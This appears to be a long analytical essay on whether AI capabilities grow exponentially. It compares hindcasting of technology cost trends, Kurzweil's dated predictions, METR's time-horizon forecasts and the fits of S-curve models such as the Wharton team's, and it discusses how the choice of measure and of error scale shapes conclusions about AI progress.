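Chess suggests that a threshold can take a long time to cross. Programs gained about 38 Elo points a year, so it took them about 21 years to raise their expected score against a given player from 9% to 91%. Extra strength was worth less once programs had passed the best humans. The cost of the computers used for top-level chess peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell, because people preferred a cheaper machine to a stronger one. Usefulness can therefore surge at a threshold and then level off.

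Jobs across an economy differ in how well a system must perform before it is useful. If these thresholds are spread evenly, a steadily improving system passes a similar number each year, and the total benefit also grows steadily. MIT Sloan's *Productivity* mentions research that found AI improving broadly across many workplace tasks and "not in sudden shocks". This is some evidence for gradual gains, though the research concerns performance rather than usefulness.

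The stages of a single job are different, because each one limits the rest. In the formula above, tripling the supply of code alone raises releases by about 9%, but if AI also tripled what people could do at every later stage, releases would triple. Gains could therefore be small today and still jump once AI can review, test and publish software in addition to writing it. Users would still have limited time to spend on new apps.

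## How past projections have fared

Airspeed records and solar power support opposite views of extrapolation, so anyone can find an example for either view. A fairer test applies one forecasting rule to many technologies, from many starting dates, and counts every error. Researchers have done this with the costs of several dozen products, from memory chips to beer. AI forecasts have a much shorter record, and people have checked only a few of them against outcomes.

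### Hindcasting

Hindcasting tests a forecasting method on past data. A researcher fits a curve to the data up to a cut-off year, forecasts each later year in the record and measures the errors. The researcher then moves the cut-off forward by a year and repeats this until the data run out. Farmer and Lafond based most of their forecasts on six years of costs. On that basis, a 30-year record yields 300 forecasts, but they overlap heavily and so contain much less information than 300 independent tests.

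A flexible formula can match past data for the wrong reasons, so a close fit can't replace a test of its forecasts. Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas, including one by the economist William Nordhaus that combined Moore's law and Wright's law, so that cost depended on both time and cumulative production. Nordhaus's formula fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their final comparison.

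One likely reason is that time and production had moved together. Suppose cost fell by 10% a year while cumulative production grew by 20% a year (measured as changes in the natural logarithm, so that they can be added). One version of the formula attributes the whole fall to production, with each extra 1% of production cutting cost by 0.5%. In another version, cost rises by 50% a year on its own and falls by 3% for each extra 1% of production. Both match the past exactly. But if production growth slows to 15%, cost falls by 7.5% a year under the first version and rises by 5% a year under the second.

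### Trend line or random walk

A forecaster also has to decide what an unusually good or bad year means for the years after it. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*, and let μ be its average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The usual method fits a trend line:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

The errors $e_t$ are independent, so a year of high prices has no effect on the next year, and the forecaster expects cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

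$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In this model, cost changes each year from its previous level by μ plus a random shock $n_t$. The shocks accumulate because cost does not tend to return to a trend line.

The cost of solar power rose for several years up to 2009 because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues used a trend line that by then lay well below the latest cost, so they forecast a sharp drop in the first year. A random walk would have started from the latest cost and forecast an ordinary decline. Farmer and Lafond found that random walks gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

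The same choice arises with METR's time horizons. The two-year projections that begin with Claude Opus 4.5 started from its measured horizon of 320 minutes, as a random-walk forecast would. Reading a future value off METR's fitted line instead means assuming that any model far above the line was a lucky exception.

### Why the errors grow

In a random walk, the forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times this estimate, $\hat\mu$. The error therefore has two parts:

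$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + (n_{t+1} + n_{t+2} + \dots + n_{t+\tau})$$

Suppose the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*. The sum of τ future shocks then has a variance of $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift is an average of *m* past changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

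$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate of progress. The second comes from estimating that rate, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast period is longer than the historical record.

Farmer and Lafond put *K* at 0.15 for solar panels, so a typical yearly shock is about 15%. The table uses this value with ten past steps.

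| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the estimated rate | Standard error | As a factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 3.2 |

If a technology's cost has been falling by 10% a year, the central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost. One standard error either way gives a range from 19% to 72%, and the outcome should fall inside it about two times in three. The forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost will fall, but not about the size of the drop.

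The faster AI trend that began in 2024 has less than three years of data behind it. Even if the trend's rate never changed, uncertainty about that rate would account for nearly two-thirds of the error variance in a five-year projection based on it.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Milk production costs fell by about 2% a year with tiny shocks, while DNA sequencing costs fell by more than half each year with very large ones. To pool such different technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the size of that technology's own shocks and by the growth in error that the formula predicts. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow a Student's *t* distribution, a bell curve with thicker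 tails than the normal distribution because the size of the shocks is also an estimate.

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, and Farmer and Lafond could rule out chance. They found that an unusually good year for costs tends to be followed by another good one, so they let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ at 0.63, the model matched the errors across all 20 years, and the pooled errors followed the predicted distribution closely enough to pass a statistical test. In the solar example, this carryover raises the ten-year standard error from 0.67 to 0.89, or a factor of about 2.4 either way.

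Part of this agreement is built in, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match these same errors. When they estimated θ directly from each technology's record, the average was only about 0.25, and the test rejected that value. Something other than momentum may therefore have enlarged the errors, such as occasional changes in the underlying rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond accept that their records are too short to show whether the model is correct. Still, it is impressive that adding one parameter made the model fit the errors of thousands of forecasts.

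Forecast errors for the 53 technologies shrank as the forecasts used more of the past, from four yearly changes up to 16. This suggests that rates of progress were fairly stable, and it favours fitting trends to a long period rather than only to recent years. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this. These results bear directly on the debate over AI because they give little support to the expectation that trends in general will speed up or slow down within a decade.

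The sample makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it was. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time. They left out 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The hindcast therefore omits the error a forecaster in the 1960s would have made by expecting nuclear power to get steadily cheaper. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies they kept are chemicals and metals, and many of those records stop around 1972, when the consulting firm that collected them published its book.

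### Moore's law against Wright's law

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 of the same technologies, treating both as random walks. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, even though it uses information about production that Moore's law ignores, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. The test also favored Wright's law by using the true figures for future production. A real forecaster would have to guess those, which could easily cancel the small advantage.

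The laws are hard to separate because cumulative production grows steadily. Each year's output adds only a fraction to the total, so a boom or slump barely changes the total's growth rate. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this effect, which implies that if yearly production grows by about 10% with shocks of 10%, the growth rate of the cumulative total varies by only about 2%.

They also showed that Wright's law forecasts best when past production has grown unevenly, because only then can the data show how strongly production affects cost. The same limit applies to forecasting AI capability from computing power. Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, so the record alone can't show how much of the progress would have happened without that growth.

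Nagy and colleagues found that forecasting errors varied about ten times as much among technologies as among forecasting laws such as Moore's and Wright's. The costs of beer, sodium and refined sugar were among the easiest to forecast. Knowing whether AI is more like refined sugar or a harder technology to forecast, such as DNA sequencing, would therefore help more than knowing which law is more accurate.

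None of these studies accounts for the chance that companies stop making or improving a product. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" because their records come from earlier studies of falling costs. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, so a product that its makers abandoned after six years could not appear. The error margins apply only while companies keep making and improving a product. A forecaster has to add separately the chance that they stop, as the builders of record-breaking aircraft did in 1976.

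### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to be checked later. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) collected 172 predictions for 2009 and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a website, graded more harshly. When 34 volunteers later graded 105 predictions for 2019, more than half of their verdicts were plain "false", according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

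The software engineer Dan Luu was harsher still. In *futurist predictions*, Luu checked the list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

| Who graded | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | his own count of 147 | 86% | at most 14% |
| Nine volunteers | for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
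| 34 volunteers | for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | the list behind the 86% claim | 7% | not given |

Graders disagreed partly because the predictions were vaguely worded and partly because they divided the text differently. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for a prediction that had failed. One wrong assumption can also count as several failures. Many of the failed predictions for 2019 depended on virtual reality becoming so convincing that people would prefer it to meeting in person.

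*Assessing Kurzweil* still calls him an acceptable forecaster, because even 30% accuracy is better than chance for such specific claims. Nobody has worked out how accurate chance would be, though, so the percentages are more useful for comparing decades. Accuracy was lower for 2019 than for 2009, as one would expect if errors grow with time.

Luu thinks most of the errors came from assuming exponential growth in almost every field. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths in poorer countries, and gains from that source cannot continue indefinitely. Kurzweil was also wrong about the shape of the trend, which was roughly linear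 and starting to flatten. By 2016 he expected life expectancy to start rising by more than a year every year around 2029, so his forecast had slipped by about 18 years in the 15 years since he made it.

Kurzweil had better grounds for his projections about computers, but there too he expected growth to speed up. Luu traces this expectation to a curve that owed much of its upward bend to a single data point older than silicon chips. Engineers at the time expected the recent burst of progress to be temporary. They also knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and Luu remembers undergraduate classes discussing it.

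The futurists Luu took from a Wikipedia list did poorly, with a best score of 10%. The forecasters who did better mostly knew one field in great depth. However, Luu chose these forecasters from memory, so the comparison is uneven.

Farmer and Lafond forecast costs quite well without knowing anything about how the products were made, but they were projecting the measured costs of existing products. Kurzweil went from growth in computing power to new products, and then to how ordinary people would live, and each step could fail even if computers improved on schedule. Many of his predictions failed at the last step. Video calls existed in 2019, for instance, but people did not make them through three-dimensional images projected into their eyes.

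### METR's 2025 trend

METR's forecast is much easier to grade because it is numerical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was released 346 days later. With Kwa and colleagues' 207-day doubling time, that is 1.67 doublings, which gives a forecast of about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, so the actual doubling time between the two models was about 97 days.

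METR changed its methods in between, but this explains little of the gap. The newer task suite gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019, which would have raised the forecast only to 3.4 hours. The March 2026 correction to the fitting procedure *lowered* the horizons of recent models. Measurement error matters more, because few tasks are long enough to test a system this capable. Even if the true horizon were half the measured one, it would still be almost twice the forecast.

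The more interesting question is whether a miss of this size should have surprised anyone. Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, gives a range of only 2.7 to 4.2 hours. But that interval covers uncertainty about the slope of a line and leaves out future shocks, the first term in Farmer and Lafond's formula. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improve faster have larger shocks:

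$$K \approx 0.02 + 0.76 \times \text{yearly rate of improvement}$$

A doubling time of 207 days is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.22 per year, which would put *K* at about 0.95. With six past years and a forecast one year ahead, the standard error is then about 1.0, or a factor of 2.8 either way. By this estimate, the forecast should have been 3.2 hours, with a one-standard-error range of roughly one to nine hours. The outcome was 1.3 standard errors above the central value. A miss at least that large, in either direction, should happen about one time in five.

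This applies a relation found in product costs to a faster rate of improvement, since even DNA sequencing improved at a rate of only 0.84. It still suggests that METR's error was normal for a quantity changing this fast and that the published range was far too narrow. The error alone is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. METR's study inside Anthropic provides stronger evidence.

Kwa and colleagues' faster 2024–2025 trend would have come closer in this case. But across 53 technologies, longer records gave smaller errors, so always using the most recent trend would probably make forecasts worse more often than better. Forecasters would do better to give some weight to both the recent and the longer trend, and to publish a wider range.

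### AI 2027

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, at least by the measures available in late 2026. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares forecasts with companies' records of their own AI use. On research and engineering work inside OpenAI, AI systems succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people about 16 minutes. Naam raised this figure from OpenAI's own to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. The figure at Google is about nine minutes.

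*AI 2027* projected that the task length for software would by now be more than 100 times that of the real tasks at OpenAI. Naam converted the companies' scores on general capability tests into METR-style horizons, which were 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The scenario was therefore at least three times too high even compared with OpenAI's benchmark-based estimate, and the rest of the gap is the difference between benchmarks and real work. Naam adds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

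Several things soften this verdict. The curve belonged to a scenario in which AI takes off fast, which can be worth studying without being the likeliest outcome. The forecasts came with a warning that real tasks might prove much harder than benchmark tasks of the same length, and they have since been revised. METR also bases its task lengths on how long skilled people take when they are new to the task. Someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would shrink the gap between benchmark and workplace from 33-fold to about threefold.

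The comparison reveals two errors. The scenario assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking, and progress has so far fallen short of that. Readers made the second error when they took a benchmark curve as a forecast of ordinary work. That error also affects forecasts based on METR's slower trend. METR's 80% horizons are roughly a fifth of its 50% horizons, so the 207-day trend would have put the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half by October 2026. That is too low for METR's own tasks and more than five times too high for work at OpenAI.

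### Expert forecasts

Experts can draw on knowledge that a trend line leaves out, but their record is mixed. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They suggest that experts may share the same information, follow one another or have an interest in the outcome. Experts also seem to have given narrower ranges for the future cost of solar electricity than the record of other technologies justifies.

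Experts underestimated the spread of solar power. The International Energy Agency's most optimistic scenario for renewable energy assumed that solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar power's past growth and projected that it would supply 20% of *all* energy by 2027. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024 and was still growing fast, so the agency's figure will probably prove far too low. But the extrapolation was far too high, because electricity is only part of the energy people use and solar's share of the total is therefore even smaller.

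Lafond and colleagues note that analysts expected solar growth to slow because the sun doesn't always shine and storing electricity is expensive. These obstacles were real, but companies found ways around them sooner than the analysts expected. The extrapolation failed for a different reason, which was that it projected installations, whereas the hindcasts had tested only unit costs. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production strays from an exponential more readily than cost does. The same caution applies to projections of AI spending or the number of AI users, because the good record of cost forecasts does not extend to them.

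The experts in METR's August 2025 study thought a large acceleration in AI progress by 2029 was unlikely. They seem to have taken the existing rate as the default, which is usually sensible and is supported by the data on the 53 technologies. Their forecast and METR's own trend both missed because AI progress sped up soon after they appeared, so the two misses are closer to one failed test of extrapolation than to two.

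## Telling exponential growth from an S-curve in AI data

An S-curve that will soon level off can look almost the same as an exponential that will keep growing. The gap between them depends on how close the S-curve is to its ceiling, and for most of the rise that gap is smaller than the error in measuring an AI system's time horizon. Researchers have fitted both curves to METR's data and reached opposite conclusions, partly because they scored the fit differently.

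### The gap between the curves

Long before the inflection point of a logistic curve, the 1 in its denominator hardly matters. Dropping it leaves an exponential:

$$E(t) = K e^{r(t - t_m)}$$

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and $t_m$ the inflection point. Dividing the logistic curve *y* by this exponential gives the relation that Modis used:

$$\frac{y}{E} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(t - t_m)}} = 1 - \frac{y}{K}$$

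When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is therefore 10% below the exponential, and the two percentages stay equal as it rises. The table shows a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential divided by S-curve | Time since passing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 14 months earlier |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 6 months |
| 50% | 2 | 13 months |
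| 75% | 4 | 19 months |
| 90% | 10 | 25 months |

The gap between an exponential and an S-curve takes about a year to grow from 10% to a factor of two, and another year to reach a factor of ten. An S-curve becomes easy to recognise only well after its inflection point.

METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose the exponential trend had predicted 32 hours for this model, but growth had reached the inflection point of an S-curve, where the S-curve is at half the exponential's value. The true horizon would then be 16 hours. Both values lie well inside the interval, so this measurement alone could not distinguish the two curves.

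The intervals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. METR notes that error bars are a bit smaller for comparisons between models, because the models' results are correlated. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, most horizons rise together, so the shape of the trend changes less. Several consecutive models below the trend would also be better evidence of a slowdown than one.

Estimating the ceiling is harder still. If the latest horizon is *y* and it lies a fraction *s* below the exponential, the formula above gives a ceiling of *y*/*s*. For a horizon of five hours, the ceiling is 50 hours if the shortfall is 10%, 100 hours if it is 5%, and 500 hours if it is 1%. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its trend. It also calls the logistic a poor fit, which is not quite right, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling fits just as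 well as an exponential. But the data then provide almost no information about where the ceiling is.

### The Wharton S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. Ge and colleagues conclude that AI capabilities might plateau soon, but they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. Scott Alexander uses the Wharton team's forecast as his leading example of calling a slowdown too early.

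They present this as a correction to METR, which they say placed the inflection point far in the future. Kwa and colleagues make the weaker claim that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without any sign of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau."

Ge and colleagues also wanted a reason to expect a plateau, since they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either view. They divide capability into two parts. The base model improves as developers add data and computing power, and reasoning improves with further training. The parts multiply:

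$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, B(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, R(d)\big)$$

Here *h* is the horizon of a model released on date *d*, *B* and *R* are logistic curves for the base model and for reasoning, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. *R* applies only to models with reasoning training. In the fit, the base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The reasoning curve was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress in base models was already slowing in 2025, but gains from reasoning masked the slowdown.

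They support the idea with a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Growth looks exponential while new components keep taking over from those that have levelled off, and this exponential phase ends once the last component has passed its inflection point.

This is because growth rates add when quantities multiply. If three components start out growing at the same rate, their product grows at three times that rate. As the components level off one by one, the product's growth falls to twice the original rate, then to the original rate, and then to almost zero. The growth rate in the theorem can therefore only fall, whereas METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. Ge and colleagues' fitted model can produce a speed-up because reasoning starts contributing partway through, but the simplified version in the theorem cannot.

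The theorem also fixes the number of components in advance, so the plateau follows from that assumption. Growth could continue for as long as new components kept appearing, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. Ge and colleagues agree, and leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether new components will keep appearing.

*Position*, a later version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, has the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". It makes the same argument and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

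### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between fitted and measured horizons. The errors must be in squared minutes, because no horizon in the data reached three hours.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Error in minutes | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 |
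| METR's exponential | Error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Probability of the task results | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 |

The single S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Ge and colleagues say this comparison is not fair, because the two curves were fitted differently. They fitted the S-curve to minimize errors in minutes, then scored both curves in minutes. METR had fitted its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm.

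The choice of scale determines how much each error counts when fitting a curve. Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of two minutes for one model and 150 minutes for another, but the measured values are four and 170 minutes. In minutes, the squared errors are 4 and 400, so the second counts 100 times as much. In logarithms, the first squared error is about 30 times as large as the second, because the first measured value is double the prediction and the second is only 13% higher.

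A logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025 that also fits the 2025 models closely must start out doubling about every three months. Extended back to March 2023, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, whereas METR's original suite gave 5.4 minutes. Its estimate for GPT-2 is thousands of times too low. But missing GPT-4 by five minutes adds no more to the squared error than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 3%. The S-curve fits well in minutes because its large proportional errors over the first four years of the record add almost nothing to the total.

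Someone who cares only about a recent slowdown might accept that, since the early models are far from any ceiling. The uncertainty in the measurements is a better reason for using logarithms. In the older estimates that METR (2026) lists beside its new ones, GPT-4's interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's from 81 to 411. Each runs from about half the central estimate to about twice it or slightly more, but in minutes the second interval is more than 40 times as wide as the first. Ordinary least squares treats every point as equally reliable, which is roughly true of these horizons in logarithms but far from true in minutes.

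Scoring both curves on one scale would still favour the S-curve. An exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve, which has a third parameter, always fits the same data at least as well as the best exponential. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two-part models, where S-curves beat exponentials by 204 to 2,875 after the same fitting procedure. Even there, Ge and colleagues scored the models on the data used to fit them, and on a scale of minutes, which the fitting procedure did not optimise.

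### Later models and the fitted ceiling

New models allow a stricter test of the fitted logistic curve, whose ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. That point falls seven weeks after the release of o3 and a month before that of Grok 4. On METR's older task suite, the two models had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve's ceiling was about three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the curve. METR had published a time horizon of 289 minutes for it in December 2025, seven weeks before Ge and colleagues' paper, but the model was not among the 15 in the paper. This result alone did not refute the curve, because the estimate's confidence interval started at 110 minutes.

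Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower bound exceeds the ceiling. A defender of the curve could object that METR had since changed its tasks. The newer suite raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Similar increases would raise the ceiling to between about 4.5 and 5.5 hours, close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

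The estimate for Opus 4.6 also depends on METR's methods. When METR (2026) excluded tasks with public details, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research problems. Fitting other reasonable success curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Either change leaves Opus 4.6 above the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview, whose interval starts at 8.5 hours, removes most of the remaining doubt.

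The bend in the original data may have come largely from the tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the older suite took between one and four hours, the range the best models passed through in 2025. The growth in horizons from o3 to GPT-5 implies a doubling time of 204 days on that suite and 137 days on the newer one.

These results refute the single S-curve with an inflection point in June 2025. They do not rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, or show that growth can continue without new components. The two-part model is harder to judge because its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and Opus 4.6 was well above both. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and those of the best systems are probably longer than that after July, when the model projects a plateau. METR's study inside Anthropic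 found fast progress through October, which is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but the study used a different measure and covered one company.

The broader claim about new components is also hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any further growth to another new component. They could avoid this by naming the components in advance. For example, they could measure how much reasoning training adds to a fixed base model each year, and predict when that gain will shrink.

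### Testing curves on data left out of the fit

Kwa and colleagues at METR fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential to the horizons of 12 frontier models. Only the exponential fitted well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96. They decided against curves with more parameters because overfitting was likely with so few models. They mention a double exponential, which can match a plain exponential over any short period and then grow much faster.

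An $R^2$ of 0.96 doesn't establish that growth is exponential, because almost any steadily rising curve scores highly on data that span such a wide range. The horizons grew about 3,000-fold between GPT-2 and o3, so even with an $R^2$ of 0.96, a typical point can miss the fitted curve by a factor of about 1.6. An S-curve doesn't fall that far below the exponential it first follows until it has reached nearly 40% of its ceiling.

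Epoch AI's April 2026 test was more demanding and found faster progress on three of four measures. It used hindcasting to compare eight curves. The four measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

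Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the first three measures, but several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent training on such conditions. The record also includes only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

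All eight curves were straight or bent upward, so this test could not show whether an S-curve would have predicted better. It still provides some evidence against a slowdown. If progress had been levelling off by early 2026, the slowest candidate, a single straight line, should have predicted best on every measure, but it lost on three out of four. The winning pair of lines benefited from hindsight, because a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known that reasoning models were coming or that they needed a separate line.

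A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did include a curve with a ceiling. It estimated each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, with ability following one of four shapes over time. Ability corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. All four shapes fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. Some forecasters use 125 years as the threshold for AI that can fully automate programming.

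| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

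The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbola in the argument for self-improving AI. The data did not shift the estimate of that date from the author's initial assumptions. The data also did not support a power law that grows more slowly than an exponential, but this does not rule out an eventual slowdown, because the curve with a ceiling did as well as the others.

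The equal scores are less surprising than the forecasts because the score mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps in the record. It measures how well each version predicts individual results left out of the fit, while the same AI system's other results stay in the data. Epoch AI's procedure leaves out everything after a cut-off date, which is closer to forecasting.

In a comment on the reanalysis, Korenblit added a line that bends once. The bend fell in early 2024, with much faster growth afterwards. Korenblit calls the result "a lean, not a clear win" for the bent line, which received 64% of the weight against 36% for a straight one.

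### Making the comparison fair

Better tests would start by holding out the right data. When METR compares success curves for one AI system, it leaves out whole families of tasks, because tasks within a family are so similar that leaving out only one would make the prediction too easy. For a trend over time, the equivalent is hindcasting, which means predicting later data from earlier data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, applies this test to the time horizons of frontier models, but cautions that success on past models cannot validate a forecast of future ones.

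The paper also omits models with horizons above 16 hours, following METR's rule. This excludes unreliable numbers, but also the systems on which an exponential and an S-curve differ most. Excluding the strongest models because they did too well tends to make the fitted trend too slow. A statistician could keep them in by recording only that their horizons are probably above 16 hours, which would still be strong evidence against a ceiling of three and a half hours.

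Forecasters should also choose the error scale before they see which curve scores better on it, and use the same scale for fitting and scoring. A logarithmic scale suits time horizons because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. Someone who wants to predict the horizon's absolute length could reasonably measure errors in minutes instead, but would then have to refit the exponential on that scale too.

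A fitted S-curve also needs a range of ceilings, which Ge and colleagues did not report. To find it, a forecaster can fix the ceiling at one value, choose the growth rate and inflection point that best fit the data, record how well the curve fits, and repeat with higher and higher ceilings. The range includes every ceiling that fits nearly as well as the best one.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how wide the range of possible ceilings might be. Suppose the exponential had predicted a horizon of 16 hours for it. If its true horizon is 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, it falls 47% below the prediction, which implies a ceiling of about 18 hours. If its true horizon is 16 hours or more, there is no sign of a ceiling. Fitting the curve to many AI models together should raise the lower end of the range, but it cannot set an upper end while growth still looks exponential, because an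 S-curve with a high enough ceiling will fit the data just as well.

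## What the measures of AI capability count

Whether AI capability grows exponentially depends on the unit of measurement. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise almost linearly, while METR's time horizon grows exponentially across many of the same models. Both measures rely mostly on tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Internal records from OpenAI and Google show that models have much lower success on ordinary research work.

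### The same progress in three units

A gain of five index points corresponds roughly to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, a rule of thumb that Naam also uses. The table applies this rule to five imaginary models, each five points above the last. The final column uses METR's success curve, with β at 0.86 as before, to calculate how often each model would complete a task that takes a person an hour.

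| Index points above the first model | 80% time horizon | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 55% |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 69% |
| 10 | 1 hour | 80% |
| 15 | 2 hours | 88% |
| 20 | 4 hours | 93% |

A forecaster could describe the same five models as improving steadily, speeding up or levelling off, depending on the measure. The models improve steadily in index points, while their gains in hours double with each step and their gains on the one-hour task shrink from 14 percentage points to 5.

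There is no special reason to treat any of these units as the true one. A scale can measure how much better one model is than another only if equal steps on it mean equal improvements, as equal numbers of degrees mean equal differences in temperature. Test scores can show which of two models is better, but that ranking doesn't determine the spacing between them, because stretching the scale leaves the order unchanged. The spacing in the Epoch index comes from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same type of S-shaped curve as capability rises. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

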